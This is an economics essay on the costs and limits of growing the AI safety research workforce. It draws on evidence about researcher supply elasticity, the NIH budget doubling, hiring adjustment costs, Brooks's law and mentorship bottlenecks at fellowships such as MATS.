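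*The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro 2026) reviewed about twenty years of studies and concluded that grants and tax credits generally lead firms to spend more of their own money on R&D. This broader literature looks even less favorable to Goolsbee, but most of the studies measure spending, which can rise while staff shrinks. In David and Hall's model, this happens whenever k is below 1. Suppose a firm has 100 researchers at $200,000 each. If pay rises by 10 percent and the firm cuts five of them, its research spending increases from $20 million to $20.9 million, and an economist who saw only the accounts would report that public money had stimulated private research.

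Headcounts are better evidence, and they sometimes rise. In a 2020 study of Finnish grants, Fornaro and colleagues found a lasting increase in R&D workers at subsidized firms, but those workers may have come from firms without grants. That matters mainly to funders who want more research in total, not just more of the work they subsidize.

### Supply over ten years, and the risk of a glut

Supply is less elastic in the short run because people need time to learn that a field is hiring, decide to enter it, and train. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say that shortages last longer when changing fields requires substantial retraining or when institutions keep wages from adjusting. Over a decade, students can choose different degrees and experienced people can change careers.

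In petroleum engineering, starting salaries rose sharply in the early 2000s, when an aging workforce was retiring just as oil prices and exploration picked up. According to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, American universities quadrupled their output of petroleum graduates between 2003 and 2013, and almost all the additional graduates were US students. That is a very strong response, but it amounts to only about 15 percent growth a year, and the percentage growth of the whole workforce was slower.

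Delay can also produce booms and busts. The classic account is the cobweb model, which Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, applied to engineering. Students pick a field by looking at current starting salaries, but they graduate four years later. If many choose engineering when pay is high, they all arrive together and push pay down. The next students see the low salaries and stay away, which causes another shortage. Write x for the percentage gap between this year's starting salary and its long-run level:

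x(four years later) = −c × x(now)

The constant c is larger when students respond more strongly to pay, and when pay responds more strongly to the number of graduates. If c is 0.8, salaries 20 percent above normal lead to salaries 16 percent below normal four years later, and 13 percent above normal four years after that. The swings die out if c is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

Students may look further ahead than this. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) modeled students who partly anticipate future demand. They found that the model fits American data reasonably well and that enrollment was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. Students who expect a glut will be slower to join a boom, so pay should swing less. Immigration also dampens the swings. According to a later National Academies appendix, after the United States expanded temporary skilled visas in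 1990, the number of engineers could adjust within a year.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, doubled its yearly spending from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, which tested the supply of scientists on a large scale. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) puts the real increase at 76 percent by consumer prices and 66 percent by an index of biomedical research costs. So research costs rose only about 6 percent relative to consumer prices, much less than an elasticity of 0.5 would predict.

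Laboratories had filled up with postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates, while the number of principal investigators, the senior scientists who run laboratories, barely changed. Many of the additional postdocs were foreign-born, and about half of those had trained abroad. Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that scientific output rose, although a funder who looked only at wages would have judged the expansion a success. When the money stopped growing, the success rate of first-time applicants for the NIH's main research grant fell from 20.5 percent in 2003 to 14.7 percent in 2006.

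David and Hall note that people who trained during a boom keep their skills after the bust, so other employers can hire them more cheaply. This does little for the postdocs, and it helps a safety funder only if the risk is still some years away when the cheaper labor becomes available. For a funder who expects transformative AI within a few years, the short-run elasticity is the right one to plan with, however students might respond by 2035.

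### Paying for people to enter the field

The economist Paul Romer criticized American policymakers for offering tax credits and research grants without asking where the additional researchers would come from. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (Romer, 2001), he expressed R&D spending as the number of researchers times their average wage. If the number of researchers is fixed, a subsidy that lets every firm bid for more of them can only raise the wage. He calculated that an extra 1 percent of American GDP, then about $100 billion a year, would pay for 500,000 more R&D workers at $200,000 each, including equipment.

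Romer doubted that higher wages would attract enough students, partly because universities told them so little about wages. His research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programs in science and engineering for application materials. None supplied the distribution of graduates' salaries, even after a second request. Of ten business schools, seven sent salary information in the first packet and another directed him to it online. Romer proposed alternatives, including grants to universities that increase the share of undergraduates earning science degrees and a new kind of fellowship for graduate students.

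In the earlier equations, Romer's programs raise A, while a hiring subsidy moves the field along the same supply curve. In the example of 100 researchers paid $300,000 each, raising pay to reach 126 costs an extra $30 million a year at an elasticity of 0.5. If 26 more qualified people were available at the old wage, employing them would cost only $7.8 million a year. That saves $22.2 million a year, or about $850,000 per added researcher, so a funder could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars finding and training each one and still save money. However, this calculation leaves out the time and experienced supervisors that training requires.

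Goolsbee accepted that subsidies could eventually attract more people into science. But as Forbes ASAP summarized his view, raising everyone's salary is a very roundabout way to do that.

### What AI safety researchers earn

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, advertised a salary range of $158,000 to $276,000 in an undated job advertisement, apparently from late 2023. By early 2026, its advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* gave a range of $250,000 to $450,000. The later range was for base salary only, and METR was open to paying exceptional researchers much more.

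Both ends of the range rose by about 60 percent in a little over two years. Some of that is inflation, and the jobs differ because METR had merged several research roles into the 2026 advertisement, including roles that involve leading a line of research. Even so, the $250,000 per researcher-year used as an illustration in earlier sections would now cover only the salary of the lowest-paid METR researcher, before benefits, computing or office space.

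Pay at AI companies has no clear ceiling. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Very few people get offers like that. Public employers pay much less. UK AISI advertised research scientist jobs in 2025 with total packages of £65,000 to £145,000, so its best-paid scientists would have earned less than METR's 2026 minimum. Many American universities pay postdocs close to the NIH scale, which started at about $62,000 in 2025.

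METR's raise says little about the supply elasticity, because AI companies were bidding for the same people throughout. Higher company pay makes safety jobs less attractive even if nothing about them changes. One way to include this is to let the supply of safety researchers depend on the ratio of safety pay to company pay, v:

L = A × (w / v)^ε

Labor then grows as (B / v)^(ε/(1+ε)). If company pay and the safety budget both double, the safety field does not grow. If the budget grows 3.3-fold, as listed giving is expected to between 2025 and 2026, and company pay rises by 60 percent, the field grows by 27 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. It would have grown by 49 percent if company pay had stayed the same.

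Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI safety. It is probably above 1 for software engineers, who can move from ordinary technology jobs, and well below 1 over a year or two for people who have already led alignment projects. The public R&D studies imply elasticities of 2 to 5, but they cover much larger professions, so they are a better guide to the engineers than to the project leads.

### Hiring from capabilities teams

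Some of the money that goes into higher pay may still reduce risk, for example, if safety organizations use it to hire people who would otherwise have done capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Goolsbee treated crowding out private research as a drawback, but a funder who thinks AI is advancing too fast might count it as a benefit.

David and Hall's formula gives a rough estimate of how much pay would rise. If there are 20 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, all able to do either job, and k is 2, safety employers face an elasticity of 40. A 10 percent larger safety budget then raises pay by only about a quarter of one percent. Pay rises so little because the safety field is small, but for the same reason its hiring barely slows the AI companies down. Olson counted more than 11,000 employees at the four companies, so losing 100 recruits to safety would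 cut their staff by less than 1 percent. The companies would also replace some of the people they lost, since the total supply of researchers isn't really fixed.

Some recruits would come from the companies' own safety teams rather than from capabilities work, which would move safety research from one employer to another. The two kinds of work can be hard to separate even within a single job. The team for OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* role aims to build "safer, more capable base models", so hiring someone away from it would reduce both kinds of work at OpenAI.

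### Better researchers, and researchers who stay

Higher pay might also attract better researchers, which a headcount would miss. If the budget doubles and staff grows from 100 to 126, average productivity would have to rise by 59 percent, the same as pay, for effective research labor to double. If the original 100 work no better than before, each of the 26 newcomers would have to do the work of nearly four of them. Even if each newcomer were three times as productive as the original average, the multiple Cook guesses for the best fifth of spending, effective labor would not quite double.

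The case for raising pay to retain staff is stronger. An organization that hires ten people a year and loses 20 percent of its staff each year will level off at 50 people. If higher pay cuts annual losses to 10 percent, the organization will level off at 100 with the same hiring. Reaching that size takes years, so a funder with a short horizon gets only part of the benefit. Pay is also only one of the reasons people leave, so a raise might reduce departures by much less than half.

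### Donations and pay cuts

Researchers who care about AI risk may donate some of their raises. If they give back a fraction d, and their donations go to work the funder would have supported anyway, the marginal cost of a hire becomes

w × (1 + (1 − d)/ε)

In the $900,000 example, $600,000 goes to raises for existing staff. If they donate a tenth of that, the net cost falls to $840,000. Getting it down to $600,000 would take donations of half the raises. These figures ignore tax and any donations from the new hire's salary. Donations cut the cost substantially only if staff are unusually generous, and staff may give to causes the funder wouldn't choose.

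Many people accept lower pay for work they believe in, which makes a small safety field cheaper to run but can make it expensive to expand. Suppose 100 committed researchers would work for $200,000 each, but everyone else with the right skills wants $400,000. If the lab can pay people differently, the 101st researcher costs $400,000. If it has to pay everyone the same, the hire adds $20.4 million to the payroll. METR is willing to pay exceptional people above its advertised range, which is a way to avoid this, though colleagues who took a pay cut may resent it.

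The discount may not last, either. Fornaro describes a 2023 study in which Howell and Brown followed small American firms that won grants from the Department of Energy. Employment and earnings grew, but the raises went mainly to existing employees, especially those with longer tenure. Howell and Brown attribute this to workers having accepted less than they were worth while the firm was short of money. Safety researchers who took low salaries when their field had little funding might reasonably expect similar raises as funding grows. Some of the new money would then go to people already in the field, even if no other employer made them an offer.

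## Hiring limits: why growing a research staff quickly costs more

Besides paying more in salaries, a growing lab loses research time because its staff have to find candidates, interview them and teach new people how the lab works. Economists call this an adjustment cost. Unlike a raise, which the lab pays every year, it arises only in years when the staff grows or shrinks.

Many economic models assume that the cost rises with the square of the number of hires:

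adjustment cost = c × H²

Suppose hiring H people in a year costs cH², where c is a constant. If c is $1,000, a lab that hires 100 people in one year pays $10 million, or $100,000 each. Hiring 50 people a year for two years costs $5 million in total, or $50,000 each, and hiring 25 a year for four years costs $2.5 million, or $25,000 each.

Gradual growth is cheaper because each further hire in the same year costs more than the one before. The last of 100 hires costs about $200,000, and the last of 50 about $100,000. Economists call such a cost curve convex. The quadratic curve is popular mainly because its mathematics is easy. It ignores the size of the employer, although 50 newcomers disrupt a lab of 100 much more than a company of 5,000. If the total cost of H hires is instead proportional to H²/L, where L is the number of existing staff, the average cost per hire depends on the growth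 rate, H/L.

A hiring cap is a stricter limit. If a lab can't grow by more than a fraction g each year, then

L(next year) ≤ (1 + g) × L(this year)

If a lab can grow by at most 50 percent a year, a staff of 20 can reach 30 after one year, 45 after two and about 100 after four, however much donors give. With the quadratic cost above, a donor could fund the same 80 hires in a single year for $6.4 million plus their pay. A funder who assumes this cost when the lab actually faces a cap will offer money the lab can't use well, and one who assumes a cap when growth is only expensive will give up growth that money could have bought.

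Labs can exceed a cap of this kind, but only by accepting weaker candidates or giving newcomers less attention. *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (Gomez Diaz, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson, 2012) points out that if a program that admits the top X percent of candidates doubles its places, it will admit the top 2X percent. A lab that triples in a year may therefore have no cap, or may have far exceeded one.

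### Finding people and getting them started

Before an employer can hire someone, its staff have to spend time advertising the job, reading applications, and testing and interviewing the best candidates. The new hire then produces less than an experienced colleague until they have learned the job.

Muehlemann and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany*, measured both parts at 1,001 German firms that had recently hired skilled workers. The average hire cost about €4,700, or more than eight weeks' pay. Recruitment made up a third of this and adaptation the other two-thirds. They calculated adaptation costs by adding up the newcomer's lost output month by month:

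adaptation cost = sum over months of [w × (1 − p)] + training costs

Here w is monthly pay and p is the newcomer's productivity as a fraction of an experienced worker's. For example, a researcher who earns $25,000 a month, starts at 40 percent productivity and improves steadily to 100 percent over a year costs the lab about $90,000 in lost work. The formula leaves out the hours colleagues spend helping the newcomer, which are probably a large part of the cost in research.

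In the German data, 1 percent more hires raised total hiring costs by about 1.3 percent. Costs therefore rise faster than the number of hires, but much less steeply than the quadratic form implies. With an exponent of 1.3 instead of 2, adding 100 people in one year costs only 23 percent more than adding 50 in each of two years. *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012) reports average costs of 10 to 17 weeks' pay per hire in Switzerland, depending on firm size. An additional hire could cost up to 24 weeks' pay, and costs rose with the number of hires relative to existing skilled staff.

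Muehlemann and Pfeifer list American and British studies that also found convex costs. But one French study found that costs rose in proportion to hires, and another found that each further hire cost less than the last.

None of these surveys covers what happens when an employer doubles its staff in a year. In Germany, hiring costs came to 1.9 percent of the wage bill and about two months' pay per hire, which implies roughly one hire a year for every nine workers. Hiring costs could rise much more steeply at the growth rates that AI safety funders have in mind.

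The quadratic form also fits data on individual workplaces poorly. *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs* (Hamermesh, 1988) found that plants left employment alone when demand changed a little and moved straight to a new level when it changed a lot. National figures look smooth only because plants make these jumps at different times. *Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand* (Hamermesh and Pfann, 1996) reviewed the later research and concluded that the quadratic assumption does worse than its alternatives.

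Hiring in jumps makes sense if part of the cost is fixed. Designing a work test and organizing interviews takes a lab nearly as much effort for two hires as for six, so the lab may do better to hire in batches. A funder who supports fifty labs would still see fairly smooth growth in their combined staff. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sudden jump would be the best policy if research spending were mainly an irreversible fixed cost, but they think this unlikely for a whole research system.

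### Managers' attention

The economist Edith Penrose gave the classic explanation of what limits how fast firms can grow in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Managers who know the firm from the inside have to plan its expansion, and they can get that knowledge only by working there. New managers take up the experienced managers' time before they save any, so the existing team limits how much the firm can grow in a given period. Once the newcomers have learned their jobs, managers have time to spare and the firm can expand again.

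A little arithmetic turns this argument into a hiring cap. Let m be the hours of experienced managers' time available each year per existing employee, r the hours per employee that current work requires, and a the hours it takes to absorb one newcomer. The highest growth rate that leaves current work unharmed is

g = (m − r) / a

Suppose a lab has one manager for every eight employees and each manager works 2,000 hours a year, so m, the management time available per employee, is 250 hours. If current work needs 190 of those hours (r) and each newcomer takes 120 (a), the lab can grow by 50 percent a year. If it doubles instead, newcomers take 120 hours per existing employee and leave 130 for current work, about a third less than it needs. If better onboarding cuts a to 90 hours, the lab can grow by 67 percent a year.

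Penrose's theory predicts that after a period of fast growth, a firm will either slow down or run its existing business worse. A few empirical studies have corroborated this, according to *Examining the Penrose Effect in an International Business Context*, a paper on Japanese firms in American industries. *Acquisitive and organic growth in Penrose's theory* (Lucini Paioni et al., 2026), which replicates earlier work, also reports results in line with the theory. It finds that buying other firms can, under some conditions, help a firm grow on its own later. This might be because an acquired team brings managers who already know how to work together. *Can companies grow too fast?*, a research summary from the business school Esade, reports that when a chain's managers are busy opening new branches, they have less capacity to oversee the old ones.

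This evidence is suggestive at best. A firm may also slow down after a fast year because it has met the demand that made it grow, and commercial chains are not much like research labs. But the mechanism needs only two assumptions, that newcomers take up managers' time and that experienced managers are hard to replace, and both are easy to believe of a small lab. (The field's mentoring capacity is a separate limit.)

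### Adding people to a late project

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is now called Brooks's law, and one reason for it is that experienced programmers have to stop and train the newcomers. The other is that the number of pairs who may need to coordinate grows faster than the team. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 people, 190 for 20 and 1,225 for 50.

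If everyone spent 1 percent of their time communicating with each colleague, a team of 10 would do the work of 9.1 people working alone, and a team of 50 would do the work of only 25.5. Five separate teams of 10 would do the work of 45.5, provided that the work divides cleanly and each team has someone to lead it. Hiring gradually wouldn't reduce the loss, because communication time depends on the team's size, not on how quickly it grew.

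Training is a true adjustment cost, and it fades. If a newcomer contributes nothing for three months and takes up half of a colleague's time, the project loses one and a half months of work. The newcomer then takes a month and a half to make up for that, so the hire breaks even after four and a half months. The hire would delay a project with four months left but speed up one with a year left.

Brooks based his law on experience rather than measurement, and admitted that it was an oversimplification. It applies best to one large program whose parts all depend on each other. Much AI safety research consists of separate projects by small teams, so communication is probably less of a problem than it was at IBM. Training may well take longer, though, since a researcher has to learn what to work on as well as how the code fits together.

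### The doubling of the NIH budget

The NIH budget doubled from 1998 to 2003, growing by about 11 percent a year after adjusting for research costs. It then rose by only 3 percent in 2004 and 2.2 percent in 2005, and not at all in the next two years. By 2007, rising research costs had reduced its real value by almost 11 percent.

Freeman and Van Reenen compiled these figures for proposals to start new projects under the NIH's main research grant:

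| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Success rate of first submissions | 18.7% | 17.0% | 7.9% |
| Average award | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |

While the NIH budget was doubling, the number of awards grew by 30 percent and their average size by 59 percent, before adjusting for inflation. Proposals increased too, so the success rate hardly changed. After 2003, the number of awards fell by a fifth while proposals kept increasing. Established scientists did worse, as did first-time applicants. The success rate among applicants who had held grants before fell from 35.1 to 23.6 percent in three years. The NIH's own laboratories lost 9 percent of their principal investigators.

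The postdocs whom laboratories had hired during the boom suffered most. About three-quarters of postdocs had found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 percent of the larger group in the 2000s to find positions in academic research. The average age at which scientists got their first main grant also rose, from 37.3 in the mid-1980s to 42.9 in 2005. Researchers aged 35 or younger received 22 percent of these grants in 1980 and only 3 percent in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen don't blame the doubling for this, since the trend began long before, but they point out that the NIH didn't use the new money to reverse it.

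Publication counts show little sign of a boom. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, but no faster than before. Biology and medicine took a larger share of the basic research budget without producing a larger share of the country's scientific articles. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study in which Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who had barely won an NIH grant with others who had barely missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published. This may be partly because some of those who missed out found money elsewhere.

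### Why the end of growth did so much damage

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the trouble with a formula that economists use for machines and buildings:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

Suppose a field of 1,000 scientists loses 5 percent of them a year. It needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size and 150 to grow by 10 percent. After five years of 10 percent growth, it has about 1,610 scientists, having taken in 220 newcomers in the fifth year. If growth then stops, it needs only 81 the next year to replace those who leave. Openings for newcomers fall by 63 percent without any budget cut, while a new class of students is already in training.

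Freeman and Van Reenen argue in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of their analysis published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the big problem with a sharp acceleration comes when it ends. The table supports this, since success rates held up until 2003 and then fell. The NIH case is therefore better evidence against stopping suddenly than against growing quickly. If the budget had kept up with research costs after 2003, many of the boom's postdocs would still have struggled, but laboratories would not have faced a shrinking budget at the same time.

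The case also can't show how much science the doubling bought, because nobody knows what American laboratories would have published without it. Paper counts ignore quality, and some research takes many years to appear. Freeman and Van Reenen say they can't rule out that the money produced more and better science. They conclude only that the data fit the idea that the same money would have achieved more if it had arrived gradually.

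Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, come closer to a proper comparison. They used national surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003 to compare biomedical postdocs with postdocs in other fields, which the doubling affected much less. Biomedical postdocs stayed in their positions about six months longer than the comparison predicted, but the number of papers per person didn't change significantly. Permanent residents from abroad published about 44 percent more, while American citizens stayed about eight months longer but didn't publish more.

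These surveys ended before the freeze had much effect, so they help separate the problems caused by growing from those caused by stopping. If rapid hiring had badly harmed quality or supervision, papers per postdoc should have fallen. They apparently didn't, which is some evidence against a tight hiring cap in biomedicine. However, the surveys asked about papers from the previous five years, so the 2001 answers include work from before the doubling. American biomedical laboratories could also recruit from a large international pool of people with doctorates in the right subject, which AI safety mostly lacks.

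### Simulations of the doubling

Grants that last several years make the swings larger. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012), in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, modeled an agency that makes only four-year grants and pays them in equal yearly installments. Most of each year's budget goes to earlier promises, and new grants get the remainder:

F(y) = B(y) − [F(y − 1) + F(y − 2) + F(y − 3)]

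B is the budget for year y and F is the money for the first year of new grants. With a steady budget of $10 billion, new grants get $2.5 billion. If the budget rises to $12.5 billion for a single year, they get $5 billion that year and nothing the next. From a steady state, a 1 percent change in the budget changes the money for new grants by 4 percent. Larson and colleagues call this the Rule of Four.

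They then doubled the budget from $10 billion to $20 billion in five equal steps and held it there. Money for new grants jumped by 80 percent in the first year and fell by 31 percent when the budget leveled off, even though the total budget never shrank. A path with a smaller first step ($11.0, $13.5, $16.0, $18.5 and $20 billion) cut the initial jump to 42 percent and avoided the fall. The NIH's actual swings were milder, with a rise of 31 percent in 1999 and a fall of 5 percent in 2005. Its grants vary in length, and it also changed their size.

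If a foundation made three-year grants and paid for them from a steady yearly budget, two-thirds of each year's budget would go to grants made in earlier years, so a 10 percent budget cut would reduce new grants by 30 percent. Unlike the NIH, which must by law spend nearly all its money in the year it receives it, a foundation can save money in good years to keep new grants steady in bad ones.

Gomez Diaz and colleagues tested a reserve of this kind in a larger simulation, which also tracked students, established researchers and the time they spent on grant proposals. The reserve kept success rates more stable after the doubling, and research activity continued to grow. Halving the share of students whom each grant supported during the boom worked less well, because it improved success rates somewhat but reduced the total amount of research.

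They also ran the simulation without the doubling. Although the budget was lower for most of the period, total research hours were about the same because scientists spent less time applying for money. This mechanism is plausible. Robert Siliciano of Johns Hopkins University told a Senate panel in 2007 that the share of his time spent on proposals had risen from about 30 percent to about 60 percent. Freeman and Van Reenen show why able scientists write more proposals when money is short. If each proposal has a chance p of winning, writing a second raises the chance of winning at least once by p × (1 − p). When p falls from 90 to 60 percent, the benefit of a second proposal rises from 9 to 24 percentage points.

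Still, the result without the doubling is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation assumes that the doubling led to the freeze. In the simulation, the doubling uses up political support for the NIH, which causes much of the later slump. The comparison also measures research in hours, not discoveries. In a thesis with the same title as the paper, Gomez Diaz (2012) conceded that one could only speculate about how other paths of budget growth would have turned out.

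### How fast AI safety organizations are growing

The September 2025 count implied that technical AI safety staff were growing by about 21 percent a year, fast enough to double in just over three and a half years. Some of this growth presumably came from new organizations, so the average existing one grew more slowly. Olson's 2026 count of company safety staff is higher but is probably based on a different definition, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

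Even staff growth of 21 percent a year is nearly twice the yearly real growth of the NIH budget during its doubling. The money expected for 2026 would require much faster growth, since listed giving is expected to grow 3.3-fold in a year. If all of it went to salaries and pay rose by 60 percent in the same year, as much as METR's advertised range rose in two, funders could still pay for twice as many people. If adjustment costs are proportional to H²/L, each hire would then cost nearly five times as much to absorb as at 21 percent growth, and the total adjustment cost would be about 23 times as high. With the exponent of 1.3 from the German survey, each hire would cost only about 60 percent more to absorb.

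Labs won't try to double all at once, because some of the money will pay for computing and many grants cover several years, which lets labs hire on a schedule that suits their managers. Labs may also differ widely from the average. A lab of five people can double by hiring five more, perhaps all former colleagues, while a lab of 100 would have to build a recruiting department first.

### When a deadline justifies the cost

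A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years has good reason to ignore most of the advice to grow slowly. Freeman and Van Reenen's argument for gradual growth leaves out any benefit of early results beyond ordinary discounting. They reply that such benefits must eventually diminish, so rising adjustment costs will outweigh them at the margin. That is reasonable for medical research, which will still be useful in thirty years, but much less convincing for safety research, which may be worth little if it arrives after the systems it was meant for.

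The example from the start of this section shows how much a deadline matters. A lab can hire 100 people now, or 50 now and 50 in a year. Assume each person earns $300,000 a year and does half a year's work in their first year, and c is again $1,000. Only work done before the deadline counts.

| | 100 now | 50 now, 50 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment cost | $10 million | $5 million |
| Effective researcher-years, two-year deadline | 150 | 100 |
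| Cost of each, two-year deadline | $467,000 | $500,000 |
| Effective researcher-years, ten-year deadline | 950 | 900 |
| Cost of each, ten-year deadline | $326,000 | $322,000 |

Hiring gradually costs slightly less per year of useful work when the deadline is ten years away, but hiring everyone at once costs less when it is two years away. Hiring at once doubles the adjustment cost, but people who join in the second year of a two-year plan spend most of their time learning. The two plans cost the same per year of useful work with a three-year deadline. Adjustment costs would have to be three times as high for them to break even with a two-year deadline. A funder might prefer the faster plan even when it costs more per year of work, because it provides 50 additional researcher-years that nobody can buy after the deadline.

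This reasoning supports hiring quickly early on rather than rushing at the end. If a new researcher contributes nothing for the first year and takes up a quarter of a colleague's time during it, the hire takes 15 months to make up for the colleague's lost time. A lab with a deadline two years away should therefore stop hiring after nine months, even if it has plenty of money left.

A deadline also makes growing quickly more valuable, but it doesn't increase the number of people a lab can absorb well. If a lab that can absorb ten people well this year hired forty, the other thirty would get less careful vetting and less of the managers' time, and colleagues would have to check their results. Whether to hire them anyway depends on how useful they would be with little guidance, which is likely to vary a great deal between, for example, experienced software engineers and recent graduates.

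Nobody knows when the deadline is, either. If AI progress is slower than expected, a funder who paid for rapid growth will have to keep supporting a larger field or let it shrink, and shrinking has adjustment costs of its own. *The Aftershock*, a simulation of the 40 percent cut to the NIH budget that the US government proposed in 2025, suggests the cut would cause lasting declines in the academic workforce. A funder can insure against this by setting aside enough money at the start to pay the larger staff for a year or two after growth ends. In the example, a year's pay for 100 people is $30 million, six times what the lab would save in adjustment costs by hiring them over two years.

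## Senior mentors: why new researchers depend on existing ones

Beyond onboarding, new alignment researchers need someone to suggest problems, catch flaws in an experiment before they spend a month on it, and tell them when to drop an idea. They need this help for a year or more. People with years of experience in this kind of research provide it best, but the field has few of them. These senior researchers will also train most of the next generation of mentors, so a shortage now means fewer mentors later.

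### A two-level model

Suppose a field has S senior researchers and each supervises m juniors. Training lasts T years on average. A share q of the juniors then become seniors, and a share δ of the seniors leave each year. Since m × S / T juniors finish in a year,

dS/dt = (q × m / T − δ) × S

With m = 2, T = 3, q = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the number of seniors grows by 10 percent a year and doubles in about seven years. With m = 4, it grows by 30 percent a year and doubles in about two and a half years. Doubling the number of juniors per senior triples the growth rate because, at these values, one junior per senior is needed just to replace the seniors who leave.

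The equation has no term for money. A funder who wants faster growth has to change one of the four parameters:

| Change from the first example | Yearly growth in seniors | What a funder could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| m rises from 2 to 4 | 30% | Staff who take over part of the supervision |
| T falls from 3 years to 2 | 20% | Full-time stipends and computing for trainees |
| q rises from 0.3 to 0.45 | 20% | Better selection, and jobs for people who finish |
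| δ falls from 0.1 to 0.05 | 15% | Higher pay for seniors |

Money probably has the least effect on T, since juniors need time to try ideas and see them fail. Raising m lowers q, because a senior with more juniors gives each one less attention. Suppose q falls steadily from 0.3 with two juniors to 0.15 with four. Growth is then 10 percent with either two or four juniors and peaks at 12.5 percent with three. The field's mentoring capacity in this example is three juniors per senior, and a funder who paid for a fourth would slow the field's growth.

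The equation also overstates growth, because it assumes that a third of juniors finish each year, however recently they started. If everyone takes exactly three years, the 10 percent growth rate falls to about 8 percent and the 30 percent rate to about 19, since a growing field has more beginners than people about to finish. Extra juniors who start today add no seniors for three years. A funder who expects transformative AI before then gets only the work those juniors do while they train.

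### What supervision costs the supervisor

Let h be the share of a senior's working time that one junior takes up, and p a junior's output compared with a senior's. Measured against a senior who works alone, a senior with m juniors produces

output = 1 − h × m + p × m

Suppose each junior researcher takes 10 percent of a senior researcher's time and produces 30 percent as much as the senior would alone. Four juniors then take 40 percent of the senior's time, but the group produces 1.8 times as much as the senior would alone. In theoretical work, a newcomer may contribute very little at first. If each junior's output is only 5 percent of the senior's, the group produces 0.8 times as much as the senior would alone, and mentoring the juniors is worthwhile only if enough of them go on to do good work later.

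Some of the best data on h come from MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with the fellow, and that the average was three hours. Dividing by a 40-hour week puts h between 0.05 and 0.08. This excludes the time mentors spend reading applications or thinking on their own about a fellow's project.

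Ninety-five percent of the mentors said that taking on another fellow would slow down their own projects. Yet their average willingness to recommend mentoring at MATS was 8.2 out of 10, and progress on their own projects was among the benefits they named most often. For fellows whom mentors have chosen this carefully, p is probably higher than h, but it may well be lower for the average applicant.

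### Why employers want people who need little supervision

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They came from companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funding organizations, and most of the interviews were about technical work.

Employers' main difficulty was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. Even when an organization has money, each senior person can take on only so many juniors before quality suffers. Employers have become extremely selective in response, because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision. They look for people who can set their own research direction and contribute almost immediately, and they trust the word of a colleague who has worked with a candidate more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

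MATS chose the organizations for the interviews from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman wrote up his impressions without counting answers, so we can't tell how many of the 23 described the problem. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reached the same conclusion after reviewing about three years of posts on hiring, but warned that much of the material came from MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd, so the review adds little independent support. The conclusion is still fairly credible, because a training program has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little room employers have for its graduates.

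Teichman found an exception at some large, established organizations. They had enough capacity to grow but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits, which a philanthropist can do little about.

Selective hiring makes sense for each employer but does little for the field. A lab that hires only people who can already work independently takes most of them from other safety organizations, which then have fewer mentors. Juniors whom nobody hires don't become seniors. In the model, this keeps m low no matter how many people want to enter the field.

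The interviewees also complained that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Some employers wanted longer trials. Others suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

### Thousands of applicants

Fellowships have become the usual way into technical safety research, and Zurek puts acceptance rates at many of them below 3 percent. At MATS, 429 people applied for the winter of 2023–24 and 15 percent got in. For the summer of 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126, or 5.7 percent, received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Applications grew fivefold between the two rounds, while the number of places only doubled. Mentors ranked 189 of the 804 applicants who reached the final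 stage in 2026 as people they might take, and MATS put 63 of those 189 on a waiting list.

A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that mentors are scarce, because people apply to many programs at once. Someone who applies to five programs that each take 3 percent has about a 14 percent chance of getting into at least one, if the decisions are independent. Applications are also concentrated on well-known researchers. At SPAR, a part-time remote program that offers projects under individual mentors, the most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications and the least popular received five.

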